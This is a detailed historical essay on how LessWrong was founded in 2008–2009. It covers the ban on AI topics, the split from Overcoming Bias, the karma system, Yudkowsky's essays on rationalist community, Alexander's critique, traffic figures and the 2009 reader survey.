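Yudkowsky opened the post by arguing that someone with an ulterior motive has to pursue the stated purpose wholeheartedly, for its own sake. His example was a writer who teaches rationality to recruit people to a cause. If the writer talks about the cause too much, he will fail to teach rationality. Yudkowsky put this hypothetically, but he applied it to his own previous few months.

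According to LessWrong, the ban covered the Singularity and artificial general intelligence and lasted until the end of April 2009. Readers joked about "The Topics that Must Not be Named", after the villain of the Harry Potter novels, whose name most of the characters are afraid to say. They called the Singularity Institute "The Institute that Must Not be Named". The joke kept newcomers aware that there was something the regulars were not discussing.

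Judging by titles, people mostly obeyed the ban. LessWrong lists more than two hundred posts from early March, when readers could first post, to the end of April, and only three of their titles refer to AI or the institute. One is about "robot scientists", and another is about CADIE, an imaginary AI that Google announced as an April Fools' joke. But six titles concern a related subject, Newcomb's problem and similar puzzles, in which a being that can predict people's choices almost perfectly makes them an offer. Readers could discuss what to do about such a being without calling it an AI. The titles also don't cover the comments, where most of the joking probably took place.

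The ban could have been meant to protect a general audience or to postpone the message until there was an audience for it. The post count supports the first explanation, since it shows that the drift Yudkowsky described was real. So does the fact that the ban restricted him more than anyone else. But if the founders only wanted to keep the site general, they would have had no reason to lift the ban after two months, unless they thought that the early posts would determine who joined and that the site could handle the subject later.

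Yudkowsky's argument about ulterior motives makes the two explanations compatible, because a recruiter who follows his advice also has to build a good site about rationality. He set out the message in full the day before he stopped, so he was not hiding it. The third title on the list, Anna Salamon's call for volunteers and interns for the Singularity Institute, fits postponement best. It appears between two posts dated 26 April, four days before the ban was due to end.

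## The split and the case for a community, November 2008 to April 2009

On 17 November 2008, the day before his first post in the AI debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky asked readers in "Whither OB?" what should happen to Overcoming Bias. Hanson planned to write less after the debate. Yudkowsky was well behind with other work and meant to stop posting every day. Between them they wrote most of the blog, so it would shrink unless other people began to contribute. The post started the discussion that led to LessWrong.

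### Three futures for the blog

One option for the blog was to find about seven good authors who would each write once a week. Another was a site where anyone could post, readers voted on the posts and editors moved the best ones to a front page. A reader had written the most popular post in the blog's history, and Yudkowsky thought other readers might match it, but neither he nor Hanson had time to check every submission. A third option was to close the blog and leave its archive online. According to Yudkowsky, "Nick", presumably Bostrom, had said that they should not continue the blog if it was slowly getting worse.

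Yudkowsky preferred a mixture in which Overcoming Bias would continue with fewer posts and some new authors, and a separate site would publish shorter, more frequent posts by readers. He said it felt premature to launch "an online rationalist community", but he wanted to try. He used "rationalist" to mean someone who works at improving their own reasoning. The Future of Humanity Institute and the Singularity Institute had both offered money if he needed it, so he could consider paid software. He wanted voting, clearer comment threads, and a way for readers to find and meet others nearby.

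Many readers welcomed a slower pace but had doubts about the community. One thought of the blog as the "Robin and Eliezer show" and questioned whether it was worth rebuilding without them. Others pointed to Digg, Reddit and Slashdot, where they thought voting had produced groupthink and weak discussion. Another reader, Abigail, imagined a member posting that the way to overcome bias was to read the Bible, and getting all his friends to vote for the post.

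Some of them suggested remedies from other sites. MetaFilter had about three human moderators and had maintained its quality for years. Something Awful charged people to join and kept the money if it banned them. One reader proposed an anonymous board as a joke, then came to like the idea because anonymous posters have no reputations to protect. He also admired Hacker News, a site for programmers whose members had recently voted to ban stories about the election. He concluded that people should vote on a site's rules and moderators should enforce them.

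Roland was among those who wanted an open site. He complained that Overcoming Bias had room only for its "top guns", and that good questions from unknown readers got lost in the comments. Another reader wanted a place to exchange reasoning exercises, as the start of a curriculum. A third thought local groups might campaign for governments and companies to base decisions on evidence. One reader, who took AI to be the blog's main concern, suggested that Yudkowsky write a book about it instead.

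### Reddit's code and the plan for a front page

Yudkowsky announced the new site on 27 January 2009 in "OB Status Update". The site, "tentatively entitled" Less Wrong, would use Reddit's open-source code. He estimated that, in theory, one to two weeks of work remained. The test version opened thirty days after the announcement.

An Australian firm, Tricycle Developments, later called Trike Apps, programmed the site. In *My First New Site is Live*, one of the firm's developers recalls starting there in January and turning Reddit's code into a community blog. It was his first Python project. Reddit's users mostly posted links to other sites, so the new site needed an editor for writing whole posts.

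Some readers disliked the name. One pointed out that a web search for "less wrong" returned 47 million results, compared with 248,000 for "overcoming bias". Another thought it implied to contributors that their posts would be better than average but still wrong. *Timeline of the rationality community* notes that some people remember a poll on the name, though Rice could not find it. A commenter under the January post supports their recollection, having "voted for" the name because it was easy to remember.

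Under the original plan, all new posts would appear on LessWrong, and the chief editors would promote the best ones to Overcoming Bias, which would serve as the new site's front page. Yudkowsky explained that Google penalised duplicate pages, so a promoted post and its comments would have to move from LessWrong to Overcoming Bias. LessWrong would have lost its best posts just as it was trying to attract people.

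The plan also left open who controlled Overcoming Bias. Someone, evidently Hanson, added a comment that Yudkowsky would use his position as an editor to promote "some posts", and that how long this lasted would depend on the posts' quality and relevance. Yudkowsky wrote that he, Hanson and Nick might separate the two sites again if readers did not send good posts. One reader thought that likely, because he enjoyed commenting but would start his own blog if he had time to write good posts regularly.

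By late February, the three of them had revised the planned relationship between the sites. Yudkowsky told readers this in *Tell Your Rationalist Origin Story… at Less Wrong* but did not explain how it had changed. When LessWrong opened to contributors in March, each site listed the other's five latest posts in a sidebar, according to *Posting now enabled on Less Wrong*. Editors still promoted posts within LessWrong, choosing which ones appeared on its front page.

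Yudkowsky's January post about the new community site also announced that Michael Vassar would soon become president of the Singularity Institute. Vassar was in the San Francisco area for a couple of days, and Yudkowsky invited local readers who seriously wanted to get involved with the institute to contact him. But the invitation was a postscript, and Yudkowsky did not present LessWrong as a project of the institute. The site's own description, *About Less Wrong* (Yudkowsky, 2009), credits the Future of Humanity Institute. Yudkowsky or others edited that page in later years, so it may not show who paid for the site at the start.

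### The opening date

LessWrong's domain name was registered on 10 December 2008, and Rice's timeline dates the test version of the site to 26 February 2009. In the test version, people could register, comment and vote, but only administrators could post until 5 March. Wikipedia's launch date of 1 February is too early, because on 8 February Yudkowsky was still describing the site as one that he and Hanson were preparing.

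The Tricycle developer wrote that the site "went live on Thursday", which could mean 26 February or 5 March. He probably meant 26 February, because he mentioned a request for bug reports as one of the first posts on the site, and Yudkowsky published *Issues, Bugs, and Requested Features* that day.

LessWrong's archive could mislead anyone looking for the site's first post. Yudkowsky moved his old essays there as "seed content", as he puts it on his website, and they kept their original dates, so the archive now begins before the site existed. It includes a post from 1 February, part of his story about aliens. Wikipedia's date may come from that post, or equally from a source that said only "February 2009".

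### Twenty points

A user's karma is the total of other people's votes for and against their contributions. In *Posting now enabled*, Yudkowsky (2009) announced that anyone with 20 karma points could publish a post. He or Hanson could also give someone permission, but he did not expect to do that often.

The barrier was lower than it looked because the software automatically voted for each new comment on its author's behalf. Someone could reach 20 points by writing twenty comments that nobody else voted on, and deleting a comment did not remove its point. Yudkowsky knew about the automatic vote but considered fixing it a low priority. The software also could not store negative scores. One user who had lost points for suggesting a different name for karma returned to find that he had 4,294,967,293 points. That is 2³² − 3, so his real score was −3.

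Voting also let users observe their own biases. Kaj Sotala noticed that he had voted for an unremarkable comment because other people had, although nobody would have known if he had ignored it. Once users needed 20 points to post, he became more careful. Another user complained in the bug thread that people voted for whatever they agreed with, and that this would drive away anyone with a different view. He wanted separate votes for quality and agreement.

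When someone asked what the posts should be about, Yudkowsky said that applying rationality to particular subjects was a "dangerous path", at least at first. He advised readers to demand more insight from a post the further it strayed from the topic, and to be very wary of "rational" arguments for conclusions they already held. Otherwise he left it to the votes: "let the market decide; but you are the market". He had told Caledonian, a persistent critic, that he looked forward to voting down Caledonian's comments instead of deleting them. Caledonian answered that Yudkowsky was closing himself off from outside ideas. Moderation on Overcoming Bias had been uneven. Another frequent critic of Yudkowsky reported that three of his comments on Hanson's posts had disappeared, but none of those on Yudkowsky's posts had. He thought Hanson had been right to remove them.

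The predicted shortage of writers did not happen. Alexander, Anna Salamon, Steve Rayhawk, Katja Grace and others had posted by mid-March, and users published more than two hundred posts by the end of April. The readers' prediction of groupthink is harder to judge. Yudkowsky had wanted to see how voting affected the tone of the comments, but nobody seems to have measured it.

### Hanson keeps Overcoming Bias

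Hanson contributed to LessWrong in its first week, with posts on how people might test their rationality and on the drawbacks of being rational, but he kept Overcoming Bias as his main blog. On its *About* page, he writes that he turned it into a wide-ranging personal blog after Yudkowsky left in early 2009. In an earlier version of the page, he gives as a reason that he had come to agree with Tyler Cowen, who had warned him from the start that a blog depends more on the personalities of its main authors than on its topic.

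The change took a while, and in April 2009 the statistician Andrew Gelman still listed Overcoming Bias among the blogs he wrote for. Gelman (2009) found it fun and frustrating to talk to people with whom he probably disagreed "on 95% of all issues". He valued these conversations because of the disagreement, and they were less likely to happen on LessWrong if its users voted down views they didn't share.

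The blogger Chris Masse accused Hanson of purging his co-authors, pointing out that links to Yudkowsky's old posts now led to LessWrong. In a reply that appears on Masse's page *Robin Hanson*, Hanson wrote that Yudkowsky had chosen to leave so that he could build a community with "fancy comment karma software", and had asked to take his posts with him. Nobody else had asked, and the economist Justin Wolfers's four posts were still on Overcoming Bias.

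Some LessWrong users later suspected that the software was only an excuse for the split. One suggested that the founders had disagreed about direction and parted on good terms. Another asked why Yudkowsky could not have built his community on Overcoming Bias itself. A possible reason came up as a joke in the same discussion, when someone wondered whether Hanson's work with the developers of Xanadu, a famously ambitious hypertext system, had left him nervous about new software. But Hanson hired LessWrong's programmers to write the code for his own new site. The surviving evidence fits a difference in aims better than a quarrel, since Hanson wanted a blog and Yudkowsky wanted a community.

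### Recruiting for every cause at once

Yudkowsky had saved a final series for the new site. In January he described it as being about "Building Rationalist Communities", and it became "The Craft and the Community". In one of its first essays, "Raising the Sanity Waterline", he asked atheists to think of religion as a symptom, because the habits of mind that let people believe in it would remain even if it vanished overnight. He asked what someone could teach people, without mentioning religion, that would leave them too sensible to accept it. On 29 March he applied the same reasoning to other causes.

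In "Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes", Yudkowsky wrote that some causes are hard to appreciate without a little more rationality than usual. He gave atheism and the legalisation of marijuana as examples, and the Singularity Institute as an extreme case. After years of "bogging down", he had thrown up his hands and "explicitly recursed on the job of creating rationalists", meaning that he had started trying to produce people who could follow his argument instead of looking for them. In the original March 2009 post, he used a joke name for the institute because the two-month ban was in force. The 2015 book uses the institute's later name.

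This account goes further than his February post, which linked only his own rationality to his work on AI. He wrote the account while the series was still running, before anyone could know how useful the audience would be. But it is still a recollection, and he mentioned no such aim when he explained his daily posting in 2007.

He did not expect everyone he taught to support his cause. He wanted the movements that depend on clear thinking to share the work of teaching it, and to accept that many of their pupils would support other movements. Invented figures show why this might work. Suppose that each of ten movements can use a month either to recruit 30 supporters directly or to teach 100 people to reason better, of whom 10 will go on to support each movement.

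If every movement recruits, each gains 30 supporters. If every movement teaches, each gains 10 from its own course and 90 from the other nine, for a total of 100. But a movement that recruits while the other nine teach gains 30 from recruiting and 90 from their courses, for a total of 120, so each has a reason to leave the teaching to others. Yudkowsky thought this problem was easy to handle, because the others could stop mentioning any movement that would not share.

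Suppose one movement's case is so hard to follow that a month of recruiting brings in only 5 people, while teaching brings in 10 even if no other movement joins in. Yudkowsky thought the Singularity Institute was in roughly this position, which explains why he would begin on his own.

He also asked movements not to argue in public about which of them was most important. The incoming president of an organisation, presumably Vassar, had told him that telling people that supporting it was the best thing they could do had brought little success. The X Prize Foundation, which offers prizes for inventions, did much better by telling rich people about a cool thing they could do. Yudkowsky thought that claiming to be the best invites people to demand proof and compare the cause with others they have already supported. He knew that a dollar given to one cause cannot go to another, but he believed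 that hearing about a second cause often makes people give more in total.

When MinibearRex reposted the essay in *[SEQ RERUN] Rationality*, a reader objected that someone who honestly thinks his project is the best ought to promote it and criticise projects that would waste the money. A truce between causes is also what the owner of a bad project would propose. The objection is strong because it uses Yudkowsky's own standards. His example of the 400 and 500 lives had taught readers to work out which choice saves more people. Yudkowsky allowed for some of this by suggesting a separate forum where causes could argue about priorities, but most donors would never see it.

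The larger assumption is that better reasoning brings people to the right causes. People in nearly every movement believe that clear thinking supports their cause, and they can't all be right. A mistaken movement that taught its members to reason better might lose half of them. Yudkowsky's proposal was therefore somewhat risky for him too, since people who had learned to ask what a belief predicts could ask the same about the intelligence explosion.

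### Silent donors

Supporters are of limited use if they will not work together. Yudkowsky took up this problem on 20 March in "Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate", which compares two appeals for money. At his childhood synagogue, the rabbi and the treasurer explained what the building cost to run, and members called out their pledges from their seats. Years later he sent several mailing lists an appeal for the Singularity Institute, which the post again does not name. People posted their reasons for not giving. Some questioned the institute's aims, and others suggested richer people it could ask instead.

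Donations were arriving at the same time, including one of $111.11 with an encouraging note. But none of the donors told the lists, so a donor who looked there the next day would find only arguments against donating. Yudkowsky compared this to a synagogue where those who refuse to pledge stand up to explain why, while the donors whisper.

Yudkowsky thought this was typical of the atheists, programmers, libertarians and science fiction readers whose support he sought. They admired people who defied a crowd and were embarrassed to say "I agree". He argued that someone who can tolerate only disagreement is as irrational as someone who can tolerate only agreement, because both suppress part of what people honestly think.

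Yudkowsky argued that people who know more should be able to do at least as well as people who know less, if only by copying them. He was answering the possible objection that a united group requires obedience, which thinking people should not want to give. He imagined an army in which only the officers understand strategy fighting one in which every soldier understands it and ignores orders because he has a better idea. The second army loses, and Yudkowsky doubted that its soldiers understood strategy at all, since anyone who has studied it knows that an uncoordinated mob will lose.

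A later essay, "Your Price for Joining", deals with people who will support a group only after it has changed to suit them. According to *Less Wrong 2009 articles summaries*, Yudkowsky compared them to fifty players dividing a sum of money who each demand 20% of it, so that their demands add up to ten times the total. He advised people who disliked something about a group either to fix it themselves or to contribute anyway.

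One fundraising appeal is weak evidence that a group loses money when its supporters stay silent. The people who posted objections might have been right about the institute, and more donors voicing support would not have answered them. Still, the distortion he described is real. If thirty readers like an appeal and ten do not, and only the ten write in, everyone on the list sees ten people against it and nobody in favour.

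LessWrong's software partly solved this problem by letting readers show approval with one click. But the complaint in the bug thread was against using votes this way. A single number cannot show both how many people agree with a comment and how good it is.

### What churches do well

Yudkowsky had also noticed that religious groups are much better at getting people to act. In "Can Humanism Match Religion's Output?" he wrote that someone seeking food and shelter for tidal wave victims would do far better to ask the Pope to mobilise Catholics than to ask Richard Dawkins, the biologist and campaigner against religion, to mobilise atheists. He suspected that this had more to do with Catholics meeting every week and seeing other people give than with their fear of hell.

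The next day, 28 March, he published "Church vs. Taskforce". He guessed that if religion disappeared, people would miss the company of the congregation more than its moral teaching. He did not want atheists to imitate church services, because he thought churches were designed for worship rather than to give members friends, help with babysitting or support in a crisis. Someone designing for those needs would probably not ask families to get up early on a Sunday, dress formally and hear the same person speak on the same theme every week. He wanted people to test such guesses by experiment.

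He suggested that groups should form around work that needed doing, such as preventing a threat to human survival, and should plan for the companionship that churches and offices provide by accident.

Some of the features he wanted to remove may be useful. Getting up early every Sunday and dressing up shows the other members that a person is reliable, and it probably deters people who only want free babysitting. A group that made attendance as convenient as possible could lose these benefits. A congregation can also continue for generations without having a task to complete, whereas a task ends, fails or stops interesting people. Still, his proposal gave readers a reason to meet in person, which he had wanted since the first discussion of the site.

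### Moderators and weeds

In April, Yudkowsky wrote about moderation again in *Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism*, arguing that "good online communities die primarily by refusing to defend themselves." In his account, the decline starts when one foolish person joins a good discussion. An articulate fool does more harm than an obvious one, because the regulars feel obliged to answer him and he soon dominates the conversation. The community becomes less enjoyable, so some of the people who made it worth visiting leave, and newcomers find a worse place and behave accordingly.

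He thought that well-educated people fail to prevent this because they learned at university to regard censorship as a grave sin. Universities can safely take that attitude because entrance requirements and high fees limit who gets in, whereas an internet forum lets in anyone. Members also tend to treat a firm moderator as a would-be tyrant. He considered this a kind of underconfidence, since a moderately competent moderator is usually trustworthy. Readers were the moderators on LessWrong, and he urged them to vote bad comments down without feeling that they needed a perfect justification.

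This is a fair answer to those who had wanted no controls, and the sites that readers had praised in November did have moderators or strict rules. It is less convincing about the danger of too much control. Yudkowsky ran the site, and a person who simply disliked criticism would make the same case for trusting those in charge. Voters also find it hard to tell a foolish comment from one that attacks something they believe. In March he had asked readers to tolerate both agreement and disagreement, but a habit of quick downvotes would discourage disagreement.

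The site's later rules reflect some concern about this. According to Yudkowsky, users could cast at most four downvotes per point of karma, so someone who had never contributed could not vote others down. A user with 50 points could still cast 200. The software collapsed any comment whose score fell to −3, so a handful of hostile readers could get a comment collapsed.

### Alexander's objection

All these proposals assumed there was a craft worth learning. In "A Sense That More Is Possible", Yudkowsky had imagined people training in rationality as seriously as chess grandmasters do, with results anyone could see. On 9 April Alexander, then a medical student who posted as Yvain, answered with "Extreme Rationality: It's Not That Great".

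He accepted that an ordinarily sensible, scientifically literate person does much better than a very irrational one. By "extreme rationality" he meant whatever the essays added to that ordinary good sense. He had gained much mental clarity from them but could think of hardly any practical benefit. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, had asked people to list what they had gained, but only a few had answered, and most of them had named nothing very practical. This was weak evidence even for a small effect, since people who have spent months studying something want to believe that it helped.

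The example of Alfred Korzybski also weakened the case. He had taught a comparable discipline from the 1930s, but his students had not become unusually successful. Alexander suggested that people often fail to act on decisions they already know are right, such as exercising or finishing their work.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had developed his methods to solve a particular problem, and that the person he had been in 2000 could not have done the job. He said that anyone who worked on AI or a similar problem would find many more of the essays useful, and even necessary. Other readers were seeing the "backwash" of that work, techniques that seemed generally applicable but that he had never designed for everyday life. One was the "Crisis of Faith", a deliberate and thorough questioning of a long-held belief, which he admitted a person might need only once a year.

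Alexander thought this made Yudkowsky a poor test case. Yudkowsky's job was to understand a rational mind well enough to build one, so questions that were only philosophical for other people were practical for him. A doctor would gain much less, because medicine already had more good decision-making methods than most doctors used, and it required so many other skills that a small improvement in reasoning would be hard to detect.

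Yudkowsky answered that the inventors of evidence-based medicine were extreme rationalists, and that many doctors ignored their work because those doctors were not. He also cited the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who had tried to persuade clinicians that a simple formula often predicts as well as their experience. Alexander conceded the point, saying he had set too high a standard for what counted and had missed cases that looked like productivity gains of 3% a year because he was looking for someone who discovered quantum gravity.

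The inventors of evidence-based medicine seemed to Alexander to have been people with a good grasp of statistics who saw a way to improve treatment, and he saw no sign that they had a philosophy of rationality. If that was the standard, he reasoned, a statistics course with some lessons on common biases would be enough. He guessed that such training could improve performance in some fields by 10–20% for those who really understood it, with most of the gain coming in the first year. He enjoyed the rest of what the essays offered, including rational views on religion, politics and morality, and thought it might benefit society. But he did not think it honest to keep promising students great practical advantages from it.

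Alexander had the stronger case in this exchange. Yudkowsky's example showed that formal reasoning can improve a profession, but not that his own essays had done so or would. Another of Yudkowsky's arguments is harder to test. In "Incremental Progress and the Valley", published a few days before Alexander's post, he had accepted that a little rationality might make a person's life worse before a lot of it made their life much better. If so, a lack of benefits among readers after two years would not show that the training had failed, and since he gave no figure for how much training is enough, it was unclear what evidence would show that.

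The objection is weaker against the argument about causes. A movement may benefit if the public thinks more clearly, even if those people earn no more money, and Alexander himself expected them to give to charity more efficiently. The objection still matters for who would join the community, because people who want a better career will leave if they do not get one, and those who stay will mostly be people who like the subject. Alexander suspected that this had already happened and that the essays had created a community of people who enjoyed talking about philosophy. According to Yudkowsky, the readers with the most to gain were those willing to work on a problem like his.

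### "Go Forth and Create the Art!"

Yudkowsky ended the series on 23 April with "Go Forth and Create the Art!", in which he accepted part of the criticism. He wrote that he had developed his techniques for his own projects, which was why so many of them concerned confused questions about the mind, and that other people's results might vary. He still thought simpler lessons, such as how to notice the conjunction fallacy, could be useful to anyone.

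He thought more of the art was missing than present. It offered little help to people who could not make themselves do what they had decided to do, or to groups trying to act together. Nobody knew how to train or test its students, or how to base the subject on experiments, and it lacked good introductory books. He thought most people did not know there was anything to learn, and that those who suspected there was usually went wrong at once. He hoped he had helped readers past this first obstacle, and he left the rest to them.

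In "Mandatory Secret Identities", the essay that had finally provoked Alexander, Yudkowsky had proposed that nobody should earn respect as a teacher of rationality without being good at some other job. Readers disliked the rule, so he now made it a request. He asked them to leave, work on hard problems of their own, invent the methods those problems required, and come back to tell the others what they had learned. He had told Alexander much the same, adding that he could use such reports only if their writers described the methods in general terms and knew the relevant science.

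## How many people read the sites, and who they were

In November 2008, in the post that began the discussion about a new site, Yudkowsky wrote that Overcoming Bias was getting more than 250,000 pageviews a month. That is about 8,300 a day. Each page loaded counts as one pageview, so someone who read three essays added three to the total.

### The counts

A notice after 50 days, probably by Hanson, gave a running total, and he published later totals in *100,000 Visits* (2007) and *Overcoming Bias After One Year* (2007). The table lists these with Yudkowsky's figure and LessWrong's own figure for its busiest period.

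| Date | Reported by | Figure | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 January 2007 | Hanson, probably | 33,410 visits and 76,436 pageviews in 50 days | 670 visits, 1,530 pageviews |
| 16 March 2007 | Hanson | 100,019 visits and 221,616 pageviews in 116 days | 860 visits, 1,910 pageviews |
| 20 November 2007 | Hanson | About 500,000 visits in a year | 1,370 visits |
| 17 November 2008 | Yudkowsky | Over 250,000 pageviews a month | 8,300 pageviews |
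| Peak, probably 2011–2013 | LessWrong | Over 15,000 pageviews a day | 15,000 pageviews |

Between March and November 2007, Overcoming Bias had roughly 400,000 visits, or 1,600 a day. Visitors in the early months opened about 2.2 pages each. If that rate held, the blog got about 107,000 pageviews a month during 2007, and its traffic more than doubled over the following year.

Yudkowsky (2008) gives the quarter-million monthly figure on his website for the whole period from August 2007 to May 2009. It is almost certainly too high for the first few months. At 8,300 pageviews a day, the period from August to the blog's first anniversary would account for all the pageviews from 400,000 visits, leaving none for the spring and early summer.

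Most visitors to Overcoming Bias wrote nothing, and by March 2007 the blog had received about three comments for every hundred visits. Hanson had invited many authors because he hoped they would talk to one another, but he had written 118 of the first 229 posts himself, and a reader told him that a smaller and more active group would produce more discussion. By November the blog ranked 7,946th on Technorati, a search engine for blogs. Hanson nevertheless wrote that blogging was less of a conversation than he had hoped, and he cut his own posts from six a week to three.

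### From pageviews to people

Nobody can turn these totals into a number of readers, and even for the same blog, different counters give different totals. Slee (2009), in *One hundred thousand*, reported that Sitemeter, which Overcoming Bias also used, counted 100,000 pageviews on his own blog, while the blogging service TypePad counted about 83,000. He thought that at least half of his daily pageviews came from people who had been searching for something else.

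At 2.2 pages per visit, 8,300 daily pageviews are about 3,800 visits a day. That traffic could have come from 3,800 people who read the blog every day, or from 114,000 people who each visited once that month. There could also have been fewer than 3,800 readers, since some probably came back several times a day to follow an argument in the comments.

Counting internet addresses instead of visits doesn't show how many people read a site either. VoxEU's *Vox reader statistics* notes that one person may use two addresses, one at home and one at the office, while everyone in an economics department may share one. VoxEU, an economics site that opened in June 2007, had logged about 90,000 addresses by that autumn but could not say how many people they represented.

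The count missed regular readers who subscribed to a feed, which delivered new posts to a program such as Google Reader, so they did not need to open the blog. Hanson acknowledged in *Seven Million Visits*, written years later, that many people read the blog in ways the counter missed. In *Eight Million Visits* he added that the same counter had been there from the start, so its figures were at least consistent. The people it missed were probably among the most loyal readers. One of them told Yudkowsky in November 2008 that he could cut back to a post a month without losing a subscriber.

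Slee's blog had about 100 pageviews a day. In *A year in ScienceBlogs*, Yong (2009) reported about 16,000 a week for his science blog, or 2,300 a day. Overcoming Bias had more than three times as many as Yong's blog. VoxEU, an economics site, had 314,003 pageviews in its fourth month, more than Yudkowsky claimed for Overcoming Bias when it was two years old.

LessWrong's later peak in pageviews looks less than twice as high as Overcoming Bias's figure for 2008, and even that overstates the growth, because it compares a peak with a monthly average. LessWrong was also a discussion site, where someone might load the same page repeatedly to look for replies. The number of readers may therefore have grown by less than the number of pageviews, or hardly at all.

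### "My Favorite Liar"

The most popular post on Overcoming Bias by late 2008 was *My Favorite Liar*, by a reader named Kai Chang. In it, Chang remembers Dr. K, a professor who taught corporate finance at his university. On the first day, Dr. K told students that every lecture would contain one lie and that their job was to catch it.

The early lies were obvious, and many students raised their hands. Later ones were harder to spot. When nobody caught the lie, Dr. K told the students that each of them had a falsehood in their notes, and gave them until the following Monday to find it. After the most difficult lecture of the course, they spent the weekend checking everything, and he rejected their theories for almost ten minutes. Then he told them that the lecture had contained no lie, and that the lie was his statement on the first day that every lecture would have one.

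Casnocha wrote in *My Lecture Will Contain One Lie* (2006) that he had heard Chang tell the story three times and was glad he had finally put it on a blog. After it appeared on Overcoming Bias, a reader submitted it to Reddit, where it got 1,050 votes, which he considered a lot for Reddit at the time. Berkun shared it with his own readers in *Why Teachers Should Lie (to promote critical thinking)* and suggested that the critic Neil Postman, who had proposed something similar in 1995, might have inspired the professor.

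The story probably spread because it takes a few minutes to read, has a surprise ending, and, unlike many of Yudkowsky's essays, requires no earlier reading. It was still drawing visitors when Yudkowsky gave his quarter-million figure, and some of them had presumably come only for Dr. K, which makes the traffic figures harder to interpret.

### How readers arrived

Yudkowsky's essays also drew attention on Reddit. Around December 2007, "When None Dare Urge Restraint", his essay about the American reaction to the attacks of September 2001, reached first place there. In the comments on *Misc Meta*, Yudkowsky's post about this, a reader named Bill Mill said he submitted the essays to Reddit so that other people would see them. He had given this one a headline he thought would attract readers, and felt rather bad when it rose so far. Yudkowsky thanked him and told him to carry on.

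He was less sure about writing for that audience. Political posts attracted worse discussion, and they broke his rule about learning to reason on subjects that don't distract people. He had also used the rush of visitors for what he called an "ad-hoc" test of the blog's new welcome page. Moving it to a less prominent place did not lead people to open more pages, but the test provides little evidence about how many stayed.

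Overcoming Bias's audience also overlapped with Hacker News's. When Yudkowsky asked in 2008 what should happen to the blog, a reader started a discussion on Hacker News and asked people who already had accounts to vote for it because it was struggling to rise in the rankings.

Economics blogs were probably the most important route to Overcoming Bias at first. Yudkowsky's website calls it an "econblog", and EconLog was quoting and disputing its posts in 2007. A George Mason economics student later recalled that, being a student there, he saw no reason not to read another great blog. Some people came specifically for Hanson. In *Five problems with doing research in the open*, Nielsen called Hanson one of the most original thinkers he knew, though he found a lot of noise in the comments. He warned in a footnote that readers might have to scroll past other people's posts to find Hanson's.

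Yudkowsky returned to the video site Bloggingheads.tv in January 2009, this time with the writer Will Wilkinson. Viewers could easily have found the essays, but there is no count of how many did. Some of LessWrong's users came from Yudkowsky's old mailing list, SL4, according to LessWrong, which doesn't give a number.

The notice posted after 50 days gave the time zones set on the first visitors' computers, which suggest where they lived. Three-quarters were in the four main time zones of the United States, with 35% in the Eastern zone and 19% in the Pacific. Greenwich, Berlin and New Caledonia had 5% each, and the New Caledonia visitors were presumably in eastern Australia. A reader in the Middle East commented that his zone was not listed, evidently because it was too rare.

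### What readers wrote at the time

The earliest commenters were a mixed group that included people new to the subject. In January 2007 a self-described "intellectual lightweight" asked for a simpler introduction. This person had studied enough statistics to recognise the word "Bayesian" but not to know what it meant. Another commenter understood little at first and then read every post from the beginning.

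In October 2008 the blogger nameandnature recommended Overcoming Bias to friends and compared it to the monastic scholars in Neal Stephenson's novel *Anathem*. But the blogger cautioned that Yudkowsky was self-taught and needed his commenters to tell him when he was covering old ground or using a term in a non-standard way, and couldn't find a conclusion in the series on morality. The blogger thought the essays were worth reading even for people who found the ideas about AI silly, and had not decided whether those ideas were silly, because finding them far-fetched might itself be a bias. A friend had once warned nameandnature about adopting the beliefs of very clever people.

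That describes well how an essay on bias could make someone more open to the argument about AI. A reader who has learned to distrust their sense that something is absurd has one less reason to reject the idea, but no new evidence for it.

Although nameandnature was indifferent to Yudkowsky's writing on quantum mechanics and "low-level AI theory", another reader wrote in January 2009 that he much preferred it to lessons on calculating the right odds, and worried that the new site would have less of it. *What's in the circle of influence?* (Zahra, 2009) listed LessWrong with Wikipedia and MIT's free courses as a reason why anyone with an internet connection could now get fairly good instruction.

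### The 2009 survey

Alexander ran the first survey of LessWrong's readers in mid-2009. He published the questions on the site and followed up with a reminder. Many answers were free text, so he sorted them into categories, and he counted having read "most" of Overcoming Bias as 75%. Alexander's *Survey Results* (2009) covers 166 people.

Of these, 160 were men, five were women and one preferred not to answer. Their median age was 25, with a range of 16 to 60. Of the 158 who gave their race, 148 were white. Among the 164 whose answers on religion he could read, 139 were atheists, 14 were agnostics and 11 believed in some kind of supreme being. Twenty-four people came from extremely religious families and another 53 from families of about average religiousness. In politics, 62 called themselves libertarians, 53 liberals, 17 socialists and six conservatives.

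Alexander gave no totals for occupation, but a commenter who had looked at the answers said most people seemed to work in computing or engineering. This worried him, because he had noticed that engineers were over-represented among believers in junk science. Someone suggested that engineers spend their careers working with designed systems, and so expect to find a plan behind a small amount of evidence. The summary doesn't cover how people had found the site.

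The average reported IQ was 146. Alexander warned readers not to take this too seriously, and one reader compared the question to asking bodybuilders on the internet how much they could lift.

He also asked for probabilities, in percent:

| Claim | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity reaches 2100 without a catastrophe that kills over 90% of people | 73.1 | 80 |
| Human activity is causing global warming | 69.4 | 80 |
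| The many-worlds interpretation is more or less correct | 55.7 | 65 |
| Drugs will let some people now alive live past 1,000 | 29.2 | 20 |
| Doctors will one day revive an average person frozen today | 22.3 | 10 |
| We live in a simulation | 16.9 | 5 |
| A creator god exists | 4.2 | 0 |
| Something supernatural exists | 4.1 | 0 |

The last two rows amused one commenter, who concluded that some people had yet to overcome the conjunction fallacy. If a creator god is supernatural, it cannot be more likely to exist than something supernatural. Another commenter pointed out that a creator might be someone running a simulation, and so need not be supernatural.

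On average, then, respondents put the chance of a catastrophe on that scale before 2100 at about 27%. The survey evidently also asked which threat was most serious, because a commenter was puzzled that someone had chosen asteroids. Alexander's summary has no totals for AI or any other threat.

The median guess for the date of the Singularity was 2067. The mean was the year 9,899, which Alexander blamed on one person who had answered 100,000. If everyone else had answered near 2067, that answer would produce such a mean only with about a dozen respondents. One answer of 1,000,000 among about 127 respondents fits much better, so Alexander may have left out a zero.

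Of the 114 survey respondents with an opinion on the Singularity, 85 preferred Yudkowsky's version and 29 preferred Hanson's. This is poor evidence about who had won their debate, because the survey was on Yudkowsky's site and respondents had read more of his posts than of Hanson's.

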